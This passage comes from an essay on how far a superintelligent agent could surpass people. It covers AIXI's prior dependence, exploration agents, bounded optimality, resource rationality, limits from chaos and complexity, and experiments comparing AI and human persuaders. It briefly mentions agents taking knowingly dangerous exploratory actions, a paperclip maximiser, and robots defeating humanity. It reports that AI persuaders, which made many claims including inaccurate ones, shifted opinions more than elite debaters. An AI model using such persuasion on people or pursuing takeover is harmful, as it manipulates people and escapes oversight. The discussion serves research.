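- **The test can make the same AIXI look stupid.** Suppose AIXI's first move is left. Put nearly all the weight on an environment where a first move to the left pays nothing for ever and any other move pays the maximum. AIXI now scores close to 0, and any agent that moves right first scores close to 1.
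- **Any computable policy can score near the maximum.** On some machine even "do nothing" comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible score.

If the agent cares only about its first $m$ actions, there is also a machine on which every policy scores the same. This machine uses the first $m$ bits of each program as a key to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment, so every action has the same consequences when averaged over all keys. This reproduces the no-free-lunch result even though every computable environment still has nonzero probability.

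The choice of universal machine can matter much more for an agent that acts than for a predictor. Researchers often treat it as a minor detail because any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator of fixed length. If a computable sequence follows a fixed rule, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of prediction errors. But a short translator doesn't give an acting agent the same protection. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, yet its bias can still do lasting harm. A predictor sees the correct next bit whether or not it guessed it, while an agent that acts sees only the results of what it did, so an early bias can prevent it from ever collecting the evidence against that bias.

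### Natural priors and added exploration

One could object that these machines are perverse and nobody would choose one, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. The scrambling machine, for example, has no programs shorter than $m$ bits, and the trick fails if the agent starts to care about a longer period. But "natural" is hard to define. One could require short translators to and from some reference machine, but then somebody has to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter also describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because it needed a stable distribution over machines and none exists.

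This reply is partly persuasive, since the existence of terrible priors doesn't mean that an ordinary one will do badly. But an agent that maximises a weighted average is only as good as the weights, and AIXI's optimality under its prior is no evidence that the prior is reasonable. Leike concludes that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence.

Another reply is to make the agent explore more. BayesExp gathers information whenever it expects to learn enough, and otherwise pursues reward. Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Tor Lattimore showed in 2013 that BayesExp becomes optimal in the long run, under a condition on how far ahead the agent looks. Leike proves that Thompson sampling does too, in a slightly different sense. For both agents, the gap between the reward they will earn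 and the most they could still earn shrinks to zero on average, whatever the universal machine. Leike compares eight notions of optimality, and only this long-run optimality is achievable in all computable environments, rules out some agents, and does not depend on the prior.

This standard has a serious weakness, because it compares an agent only with what it could still earn. An agent that has gone the wrong way in HeavenHell can never earn anything again, so it counts as perfectly optimal. Leike and Hutter also note that BayesExp must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, will very probably be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike proves that Thompson sampling's average regret per step falls to zero if the agent looks far enough ahead and the environment always lets it recover from its mistakes, which is not true of a world with fatal accidents.

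Exploration can be wasteful even when no mistake is fatal. In an example of Leike's, a safe lever always gives a reward slightly below 1, and exactly one of $n$ other levers gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Suppose $n$ is 100, the safe lever gives 0.999, and the agent has 100 pulls. Staying with the safe lever loses 0.1 in total compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries the other levers until it finds the best one, which loses about 50 on average. Most people would think the agent that stayed with the safe lever chose better, even though it never learns which lever is best.

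### Tasks of human interest

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, suggest another approach. If the set of all computable tasks seems too broad, one could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest". They say that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees and introduce further strong assumptions. A softer version would keep every task but give more weight to the interesting ones, for example by choosing a different universal machine. In practice, they suggest, this might mean collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate predictor on it.

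This proposal deals well with the strangest environments, because hardly anyone wants an agent that excels in a world that forever rewards one arbitrary first move. It does not remove traps, because people care about many irreversible choices, such as whether to have an operation. Someone must also decide which environments are interesting and how much weight each gets. If one agent is better at medicine and another at law, those weights determine which is more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues say they use the score as a guide to what happens as the range of tasks widens, rather than literally.

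### What "all tasks" has to specify

A defensible claim about all tasks must specify which environments it covers, and must either weight them or hold in each one. It must also specify what the agent knows at the start, because HeavenHell is impossible for a newcomer but trivial for an agent told which way to go. Finally, it must specify the period over which rewards count. Searching for a lever that yields 0.001 more reward per pull is foolish with 100 pulls, but with ten million pulls the search would gain many times more reward than it loses.

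Efficiency relative to humans avoids some of these problems because it does not require the agent to be the best. If the two HeavenHell environments are equally common and nobody can tell them apart, people cannot suggest a better first move than the agent's, so its choice is efficient even though it will lose everything half the time. Uniform averaging makes efficiency even easier to achieve. If all arrangements of coins in boxes are equally common, nobody can improve on any search that doesn't reopen boxes.

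Efficiency doesn't depend on a universal machine either, because its averages are based on how often cases actually occur, not on the lengths of programs. But someone still has to choose which cases to include. If going left is the better choice in 60% of them, an agent that always goes right is inefficient relative to anyone who can suggest going left. In another collection, where left is better in only 40% of cases, the same agent is efficient. For environments that nobody has encountered, there may be no frequencies to use.

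No agent does at least as well as every person in every computable environment. Whenever an agent and a person would act differently after the same history, there is a "buddy environment" that from then on gives the person rewards forever and the agent none. This makes the agent inefficient only if people can tell that they are in such an environment. If they can, and the agent has the same information, it can take the same action as they do.

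The dogmatic prior is a more serious problem for efficiency. Anyone who watches AIXI get two bits out of three wrong could advise it to toss a coin instead. AIXI would then be inefficient relative to an ordinary onlooker, despite having unlimited computation and giving every computable hypothesis some probability. So besides having a range of hypotheses at least as wide as ours, an agent must give the good ones enough weight to act on them, or be willing to test them. The boundedly rational inductive agent of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer has to test any hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the agent itself estimates, so it could not stay dogmatic in this way. But in an environment like HeavenHell, a single test of a bad hypothesis could lose it all future reward.

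## The best use of limited computation

AIXI has unlimited computation, but a real agent has to act before it has worked everything out. A chess program could in principle follow every line of play to the end and then choose the best move. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that such a program may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it would lose every game on time, even against a program that plays mediocre moves quickly.

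### Satisficing and type II rationality

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon suggested that sensible decision-makers often set an "aspiration level" and take the first option that reaches it, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose one of seven gambles. If the second gamble pays at least $5.50 whatever happens, she may take it without looking at the other five.

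This sounds like settling for second best, but it can be optimal when searching has a cost. Suppose a house attracts one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000. Offers stay open, and each week of waiting costs the seller £2,000. If her best offer so far is $x$ thousand pounds, another week will improve it on average by

$$\frac{(300 - x)^2}{200}$$

thousand pounds. At £280,000 the expected improvement is exactly £2,000, so she should accept the first offer of at least that much. If waiting cost only £500 a week, she should hold out for £290,000.

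The seller can work out the right aspiration level only because she knows how the offers vary, and working it out takes effort too. In 1971 I. J. Good, who had earlier described the ultraintelligent machine, distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after deducting for the effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian take this to mean that a type II chess program with a minute per move would examine the positions that lead it to the best move it could find in that time. They object that choosing those positions is itself a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move.

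### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid this difficulty by comparing whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine $M$ and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ if no other program that $M$ can run does better on average:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ contains every program the machine can run, and $V$ is the average utility of the outcome when the machine runs a given program, with each environment weighted by its probability. Slow thinking needs no separate penalty because $V$ already includes the effect of any delay on the outcome.

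A bounded-optimal program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs, and at least one of them must have the best average result in tournament chess, though we cannot tell which one from this argument.

The best program for a limited machine may also behave differently from an ideal reasoner. If two players with no computational limits know how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma they will play, their only equilibrium is to betray each other in every round. But Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players whose memories are small enough relative to the number of rounds have an equilibrium in which they almost always cooperate.

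One example is a machine that reads postcodes and sends letters to the right bins. It can use several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to sort the current one using its best reading so far, or reject it. If it knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, the best program runs the most accurate network that can finish in time.

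If the next letter's arrival time is uncertain, running several networks in turn may be better. Suppose the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A fast network takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time.

| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.8 × 60% = 48% |
| Slow network only | 0.5 × 90% = 45% |
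| Fast network, then slow | 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 57% |

In Russell and Subramanian's simulations, which used 40 networks, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network when letters arrived every ten seconds on average. The sequence needed no extra hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. Russell and Subramanian give methods for finding the best sequence, but their proof covers only machines that run a fixed list of procedures. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there are many more kinds of program to choose from.

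### Ignoring constant factors

They therefore also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program $l$ meets it if there is some fixed number $k$ such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, $l$ on a machine $k$ times faster does at least as well as any other program on the original machine:

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

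$V^*$ is a program's worst result in environments of complexity $n$. Computer scientists ignore constant factors in the same way when they compare algorithms. Suppose the fastest program for sorting $n$ names takes $n \log_2 n$ steps. A program that takes three times as many steps is asymptotically optimal, with $k = 3$, but one that takes $n^2$ steps is not, because the speedup it needs to match the fastest program grows with $n$. It needs a machine about 100 times faster for a thousand names and about 50,000 times faster for a million.

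A program can meet this standard and still be of little use, because $k$ may be enormous. If a program needs a machine a million times faster than the one it has, people may easily find better answers.

### Resource rationality in people

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to the human brain, under the name resource rationality. They look for the mental shortcut, or heuristic, with the best balance of results and costs:

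$$h^* = \arg\max_{h}\big(E[\text{utility of the result}] - E[\text{cost of thinking}]\big)$$

The comparison of heuristics accounts for the time and mental effort that a person could have used for something else. It includes only heuristics that a brain can carry out.

This can explain some apparent errors. In anchoring bias, people estimate a number by starting from a first guess and adjusting it too little. If each adjustment takes time, stopping early may be sensible, and Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring results fit the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. But an onlooker who knows the first guess can still predict which way the estimate will be wrong. Making the best use of limited computation can therefore leave a predictable bias, which epistemic efficiency rules out.

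Another example is probability matching. If the left-hand lamp lights up 70% of the time and the right-hand lamp 30%, people tend to guess "left" about 70% of the time. They are then right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, compared with 70% if they always guessed "left". Someone who imagines a single outcome and bets on it would behave this way. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2014 analysis by Vul and colleagues, in which one imagined outcome is enough if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. Higher stakes justify imagining more outcomes, and in experiments, people do move towards always choosing the likelier option when they can win more money.

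People do not match the ideal exactly, though. In planning experiments, they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and about 55% of their planning steps matched the optimal strategy. In simple perceptual tasks, people gather more evidence than is worthwhile before deciding. *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to reading.

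In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that researchers assume a different limit for each kind of task: time for decisions, storage for memory, and the number of variables for reasoning. With so much choice, a researcher may be able to find a limit that makes almost any behaviour look optimal, much as an observer can make any behaviour look rational by choosing suitable preferences. The commentators propose using the same limit for every task, on the amount of information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths agree that researchers should ideally measure the limits independently, and admit that the difficulty of doing so can make their models hard to refute.

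In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slide from recommending a research method to claiming that people really are resource-rational. Another commentator, Colombo, asks why anyone ought to meet this standard and how far a person must fall short of it to count as irrational. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) replied that they are offering an advance in method. The method has clearly been productive, but evidence that people are nearly optimal is only as reliable as the measurements of their limits.

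### Efficient, but far from the best program

A chess program that spends nine-tenths of its time re-examining positions it has already evaluated may still play so well that nobody can suggest a better move. This would make it efficient at chess relative to people. But it would be far from bounded-optimal, because the same machine would play better without the repeated work.

Programs in use today are probably far from the best for their machines. Genewein and colleagues attribute the falling cost of training AI systems to a fixed standard largely to many small improvements in algorithms. At their long-run rate of about threefold a year, ten years of improvements reduce the computation needed by a factor of almost 60,000. They also cite an estimate of sixfold a year for modern systems. Gains of this size would not have been possible if the earlier programs had been close to the best for their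 hardware.

### The best program, beaten by a specialist

A bounded-optimal agent can also be worse than a person at some task. Suppose an agent has 10 units of computation to divide between task A, which is worth 100 points, and task B, which is worth 1. If it spends $x$ units on a task, its performance there is $1 - e^{-x}$. With $a$ units on A and $b$ on B, its total score is

$$100(1 - e^{-a}) + (1 - e^{-b}), \qquad a + b = 10$$

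At the best split, a little more computation would add the same value on either task, so $100e^{-a} = e^{-b}$. This gives $a - b = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so the agent should use about 7.3 units on A and 2.7 on B. It then reaches 93% on B, less than a human specialist who reaches 95%.

| Split (A, B) | Performance on A | Performance on B | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3, 2.7 (best) | 99.93% | 93.3% | 100.865 |
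| 7.0, 3.0 (matches the specialist) | 99.91% | 95.0% | 100.859 |
| 5.0, 5.0 | 99.33% | 99.3% | 100.319 |

The specialist would be giving the agent bad advice if she told it to think harder about B, because matching her would gain it 0.017 points on B and lose it 0.023 on A. But if she tells the agent her answer, it can use that and spend all 10 units of computation on A, which raises its total by about 0.08 points. The agent is therefore inefficient relative to her, although no other split of its own computation would be better.

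The agent could easily beat her on B if B were worth more or if it had more computation. With the best split, it would reach 95.2% on B if B were worth 2 points instead of 1, or 95.9% if B were still worth 1 point but the agent had an eleventh unit of computation.

An agent that can be efficient at any task that matters enough is thus very different from one that is efficient at every task at once. In this example, reaching 95% on a task like B takes about 3 units. With 10 units, the agent could match any one of a thousand such specialists, or any three of them together, but it would need about 3,000 units to match all thousand at the same time. The specialists can all perform at this level simultaneously because each has her own brain.

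A superintelligence might have enough computation to outdo all of humanity's specialists at once, but that depends on how much hardware it has and what else it wants to use that hardware for. It could much more plausibly be efficient at anything it considered important, which is enough for many of the conclusions people draw from efficiency. If someone thinks of a plan that would produce vastly more paperclips, it is the kind of plan that a paperclip maximiser has every reason to spend computation on finding and assessing.

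However, the agent's own preferences determine which tasks matter enough to spend much computation on, and people might care most about Task B. The agent also has to notice that a task is important before spending much computation on it, and some tasks look trivial until somebody has thought about them for a while.

### Deciding how long to think

A chess player with an hour left on her clock might spend a minute deciding how long to think about her next move. She might first spend a few seconds deciding whether that minute is worthwhile. If every decision required an earlier one about how long to spend on it, she would never move.

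The regress ends if, at some level, she follows a rule without deliberating about it. The economists Gabaix and Laibson proposed one such rule in 2005, which is to take another step of thought only if its immediate benefit seems to outweigh the time and effort involved. This rule can go wrong when two steps are useful together but neither is useful alone. Lieder and Griffiths nonetheless report that it correctly predicted how people search for information in a simple task. Online chess players also seem to have workable rules. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* uses a chess engine and a large set of real games to show that players' thinking times reflect how much they would gain from thinking further.

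Russell and Subramanian describe a rule that works even if the agent doesn't know when it will have to stop. The agent runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. On a machine four times faster, this does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline. If the deadline comes after 10 seconds, for example, the faster machine has done 40 seconds' worth of work. The first five programs take $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ seconds' worth, so the machine has finished the one designed for 16 seconds, which is at least as good as the best for 10.

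This slows the agent by a factor of four, and someone still has to supply a good program for each deadline. If there is no deadline but the result loses value with every second of delay, the agent also has to know how good an answer is good enough. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level for this purpose, so their solution includes satisficing.

More generally, bounded optimality leaves the problem to the designer. A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to prove that it is thinking for the right length of time, because its designer has already chosen it for its results. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as moving the decision up one level, from the agent to its design. But the designer also has limited time, and must search through all the programs the machine could run.

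Lieder and Griffiths say that in people, evolution, childhood development and learning do the designer's job. They don't expect perfect results, since a mind may need heuristics even for choosing its heuristics. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the problem evolution would have to solve to make minds resource-rational is itself intractable, meaning roughly that the work needed to solve every case grows unmanageably as the problem gets larger. Evolution may still find good heuristics, but we can't assume it has found the best ones.

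### No recipe for every problem

Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can specify how an agent should best use a fixed amount of computation, such as ten hours on a particular computer, on any given problem. In one of their examples, the agent chooses just once between a guaranteed 0.6 and the earlier bet on a binary digit of π, this time the $10^{100}$-th digit. Standard decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice.

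Bounded optimality gives a strange result if this bet is the only problem in the environment. One very short program takes the bet and another takes the 0.6. If the digit is 1, the first program is the best for any machine, but nobody can know this without knowing the digit. Similarly, for any single question with a definite answer, the best program prints the right answer immediately, and the designer has to answer the question to find that program.

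Under this definition, the best program behaves more sensibly when there are too many problems for it to store all the answers. Betting on many unpredictable digits earns about 0.5 per bet on average, so a program that takes the 0.6 instead does better. The boundedly rational inductive agent also needs many problems, because it has to learn from experience. Bounded-optimal agents are generally hard to design. Oesterheld and his co-authors can construct boundedly rational inductive agents for a wide range of problems, but without any guarantee about the agents' early choices.

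The lack of a general recipe is less of a problem for claims of efficiency, because people don't have one either. A critic who says an agent should have thought for another hour must be able to foresee that the hour would be worth it. Sometimes this is possible, as when an engineer knows that a certain kind of calculation goes wrong so often that it always deserves a second check. An agent that skips the check is then inefficient relative to her.

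## Limits that physics, mathematics and missing information set

A better computer would ease the trade-offs a bounded-optimal program must make, but some limits apply to every computer. Genewein and colleagues sort these limits into six kinds in their DeepMind report. Some are far above anything people can do, while others already restrict people as much as they would a superintelligence.

| Limit | What it rules out | Room above people |
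|---|---|---|
| Physics | Sending signals faster than light, or erasing information without using energy | Enormous: light is roughly three million times faster than the fastest nerve signals |
| Real time | Speeding up a process that nobody can simulate precisely enough | Little: a medical trial with a five-year follow-up takes anyone five years |
| Physical manipulation | Building certain arrangements of matter at all, or building anything instantly | Unknown for most products |
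| Ignorance | Predicting or controlling what depends on facts nobody has measured well enough | Sometimes none, as in a fair lottery |
| Complexity | Solving every case of certain problems quickly | Depends on whether the cases that come up are hard ones |
| Logic | Writing a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Large: a system could prove many new theorems without being able to decide every question |

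Genewein and his co-authors warn that it is still hard to tell from these limits whether a particular feat is possible. Their examples are curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, and restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity. As far as anyone knows, a cure for ageing would break no law of physics. Finding one would take at least as long as the necessary experiments, but nobody knows which experiments those are. An agent with a better theory of ageing might need fewer of them.

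### Information that thinking cannot replace

Suppose someone picks a whole number from one to a million and answers only yes-or-no questions about it. Twenty answers can distinguish $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possibilities, but nineteen can distinguish only half as many. So no agent, however intelligent, can be sure of finding the number in fewer than twenty questions. A child who halves the range each time needs at most twenty. The agent can be sure of beating her only by getting information in some other way, such as watching the person write the number down.

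In a chaotic system, even very good information soon loses its value, because small errors in describing the system's present state grow exponentially. If the error starts at $\delta_0$, then after a time $t$ it is about

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{t/\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches $\Delta$, it lasts for

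$$T = \tau \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides $\delta_0$ by 1,000, which extends the forecast by $\tau \ln 1000$, or about seven Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time is a day, each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about a week.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as an example. Simulations of the atmosphere work fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past records for the same place. Better instruments can extend the useful range of forecasts somewhat, but quantum physics rules out perfect measurement, so the initial measurement error $\delta_0$ can never be zero.

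Pinball is a smaller example. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Suppose a person can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, about a million times the width of an atom. An atom-sized error would take between eight and nine bounces to grow that large, so she can predict only about three bounces. A machine with atomic precision could predict four times as many, but neither could predict where the ball will be after thirty.

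Some facts about chaotic systems remain predictable. For example, someone who has watched thousands of pinball games can say how often the ball ends up in each part of the table. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such regularities, but they add that in some systems the long-run frequencies also change unpredictably.

An agent may also be able to avoid needing the prediction. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which can swing chaotically but is forced into a predictable upright position if vibrated rapidly enough. In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on LessWrong, a commenter says that people with a trustworthy question-answering AI would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things, rather than for the predictions themselves. For example, a farmer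 who can't find out whether it will rain next month can still install irrigation.

### Searching through every combination

More computation can bring equally small gains. Suppose a museum wants to choose the best exhibition from $n$ paintings, and each painting can be in or out. There are $2^n$ possible exhibitions. If the only way to find the best is to evaluate them all, a computer that can evaluate $C$ of them can handle

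$$n = \log_2 C$$

paintings. A thousand times more computation adds $\log_2 1000$, or about ten. A computer that can check a trillion exhibitions can handle about 40 paintings, and a thousand such computers can handle about 50. With 300 paintings, there are more possible exhibitions than atoms in the observable universe.

But few people have to check every combination. If each painting adds the same amount to an exhibition regardless of what hangs beside it, the museum can judge the paintings one at a time, which takes 300 judgements instead of $2^{300}$. Real exhibitions fall in between, because some paintings clash. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force search fails in nearly every non-toy domain, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. Programs learn which options to ignore and how to estimate the value of a position without playing it out to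 the end.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, which means roughly that a method for solving every case quickly would also quickly solve every problem whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, a superintelligence cannot have one either. However, *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that such results are mainly about deterministic methods that work for arbitrary cases. A delivery company, for example, needs good routes only for its own customers.

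According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, people have solved travelling-salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities. The number of possible routes through that many cities has more than 386,000 digits, so nobody checked them one by one. A program can discard all the routes that begin in a certain way once it has shown that even the best of them would be longer than a route it already has. By 2007, researchers had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A superintelligent agent would therefore have almost no room to shorten this tour, even though the general problem is intractable.

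A company can also change the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse robots, which may be worse than people at finding their way around but can follow lines or barcodes on the floor.

Machines play chess and Go far better than people do, although both games belong to a class of problems that become steeply harder as they grow. A player who sees slightly further ahead than her opponent may win almost every game. These games are counterexamples to an argument that the same article reconstructs, based partly on the writings of Ramez Naam. According to that argument, AI will never have much of an advantage because most interesting problems are hard in this way, so a much better computer can solve only slightly larger ones, gains only slightly more and makes little difference to the world. These limits on computers also apply to brains. The article quotes the computer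 scientist Scott Aaronson, who says robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-hard problems quickly. They would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution.

### No headroom, little headroom and much headroom

Heninger and Johnson describe two ways a task can have little headroom. People may already do it almost perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, or it may be so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. In both cases, an agent's superiority would be hard to see, even if nobody could find a foreseeable error in its work.

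Suppose an agent and a human valuer each estimate what homes will sell for. The agent always gives the average price that the available facts imply. Unless the price is published in advance, the valuer's estimate is £5,000 above or below the agent's. Actual prices also vary around the average in ways nobody can foresee.

| Kind of sale | Unforeseeable variation | Valuer's typical error | Agent's typical error | How often the agent is closer |
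|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, published price (no headroom) | £0 | £0 | £0 | Never: they tie |
| Auction with excitable bidders (little headroom) | £15,000 | £15,800 | £15,000 | 57% |
| Identical flats in a new block (much headroom) | £1,000 | £5,100 | £1,000 | 99% |

The typical errors are root-mean-square errors, and the last column assumes that prices follow a bell curve. The agent is efficient in all three rows, but its superiority is obvious only in the last. At the auctions, an observer would need to see more than 200 sales to clearly distinguish the agent's lead from luck. An AI system that scores about the same as human experts may still be efficient, because neither may have much room to improve.

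A small lead can still be valuable. If the agent bet at even odds that its auction estimates would be closer than the valuer's, it would be ahead after 100 bets about nine times out of ten. It might also do better by choosing different tasks, such as buying identical flats if it cannot predict auctions.

Experts' scores alone are not enough to determine how much improvement is possible. If all the valuers' estimates are off by about £15,800, the valuers may be close to the best possible accuracy, or they may all be overlooking the same useful fact.

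### Have people already reached the ceiling?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games give a misleading impression of how far AI can surpass people. Machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, but most tasks do not require fast calculation. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast parts and keep control of the whole system. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

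In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a high "irreducible error" in many tasks and think people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They acknowledge that neither prediction is precise yet, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasters or limited patience in persuaders.

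Chaos gives the prediction about persuasion some support. Heninger and Johnson report that individual neurons can behave chaotically, and think it likely that this makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. That would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. But they say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. A persuader also only needs to find arguments that work more often than other people's, which doesn't require predicting what each listener will do.

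Yudkowsky answers arguments from limits by saying that "bounded" does not imply "small". A supernova's heat is finite, for example, but a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the existence of limits that a superintelligence would be only slightly better than people. But it does not show how high the limit is for any particular task, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about particular tasks.

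*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that a general argument from chaos would prove too much, because people live in the same chaotic world and still make plans that work, and most of us expect them to keep making discoveries. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Narayanan and Kapoor do not need such a broad claim for their two predictions. Their forecasting prediction is also fairly easy to check, since anyone can score forecasts against election results.

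### Experiments on persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

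The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which positions to argue for and spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and the best could win £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after using a coaching tool for about eight hours, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

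| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are relative to the control group. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, and the other leads come from an analysis of all three experiments together. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

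The AI's advantage depended on how fast it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under these limits. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

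Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slower than machines, but think this is irrelevant in most areas. Speed mattered a great deal in these conversations. However, the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders could not use prepared passages. They also had none of the simple automated tools that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows. People with such tools might have closed some of the gap.

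In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on how much they gave.

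These experiments do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they stated it. Changing one's opinion about a policy requires no sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised earlier experiments in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies to a donation of up to £1. A direct test would have to measure how often AI and trained people can get someone to act clearly against her own interests. Researchers could ethically attempt this only if the possible harm was small.

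The results are better evidence against the broader idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion. The AI changed opinions by about 13 points and elite debaters by about 8, so the debaters were well short of that limit in this kind of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may do better in speech, or when they already know the person they want to persuade.

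The experiments also don't show that the AI was efficient at persuasion, because a debater might still have been able to tell that some of its replies would backfire. Researchers could test this by letting debaters edit the AI's replies before it sent them and seeing whether the edited replies changed more minds.

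## Testing an AI's estimates for predictable error

Researchers can score many of an AI's forecasts within weeks, so its estimates are easier to test for efficiency than its skill at persuasion. Once the outcomes are known, they check whether people could have predicted the direction of the errors from what they knew when the forecasts were made. Researchers can find some errors even sooner, when the forecasts contradict one another or people can predict how the AI will revise them.

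### Errors and what people knew

Suppose a researcher has an AI's forecasts $A_i$, the outcomes $X_i$, and some fact $z_i$ that people knew when the AI made each forecast. She can fit a straight line to the errors:

$$A_i - X_i = c_0 + c_1 z_i + \varepsilon_i$$

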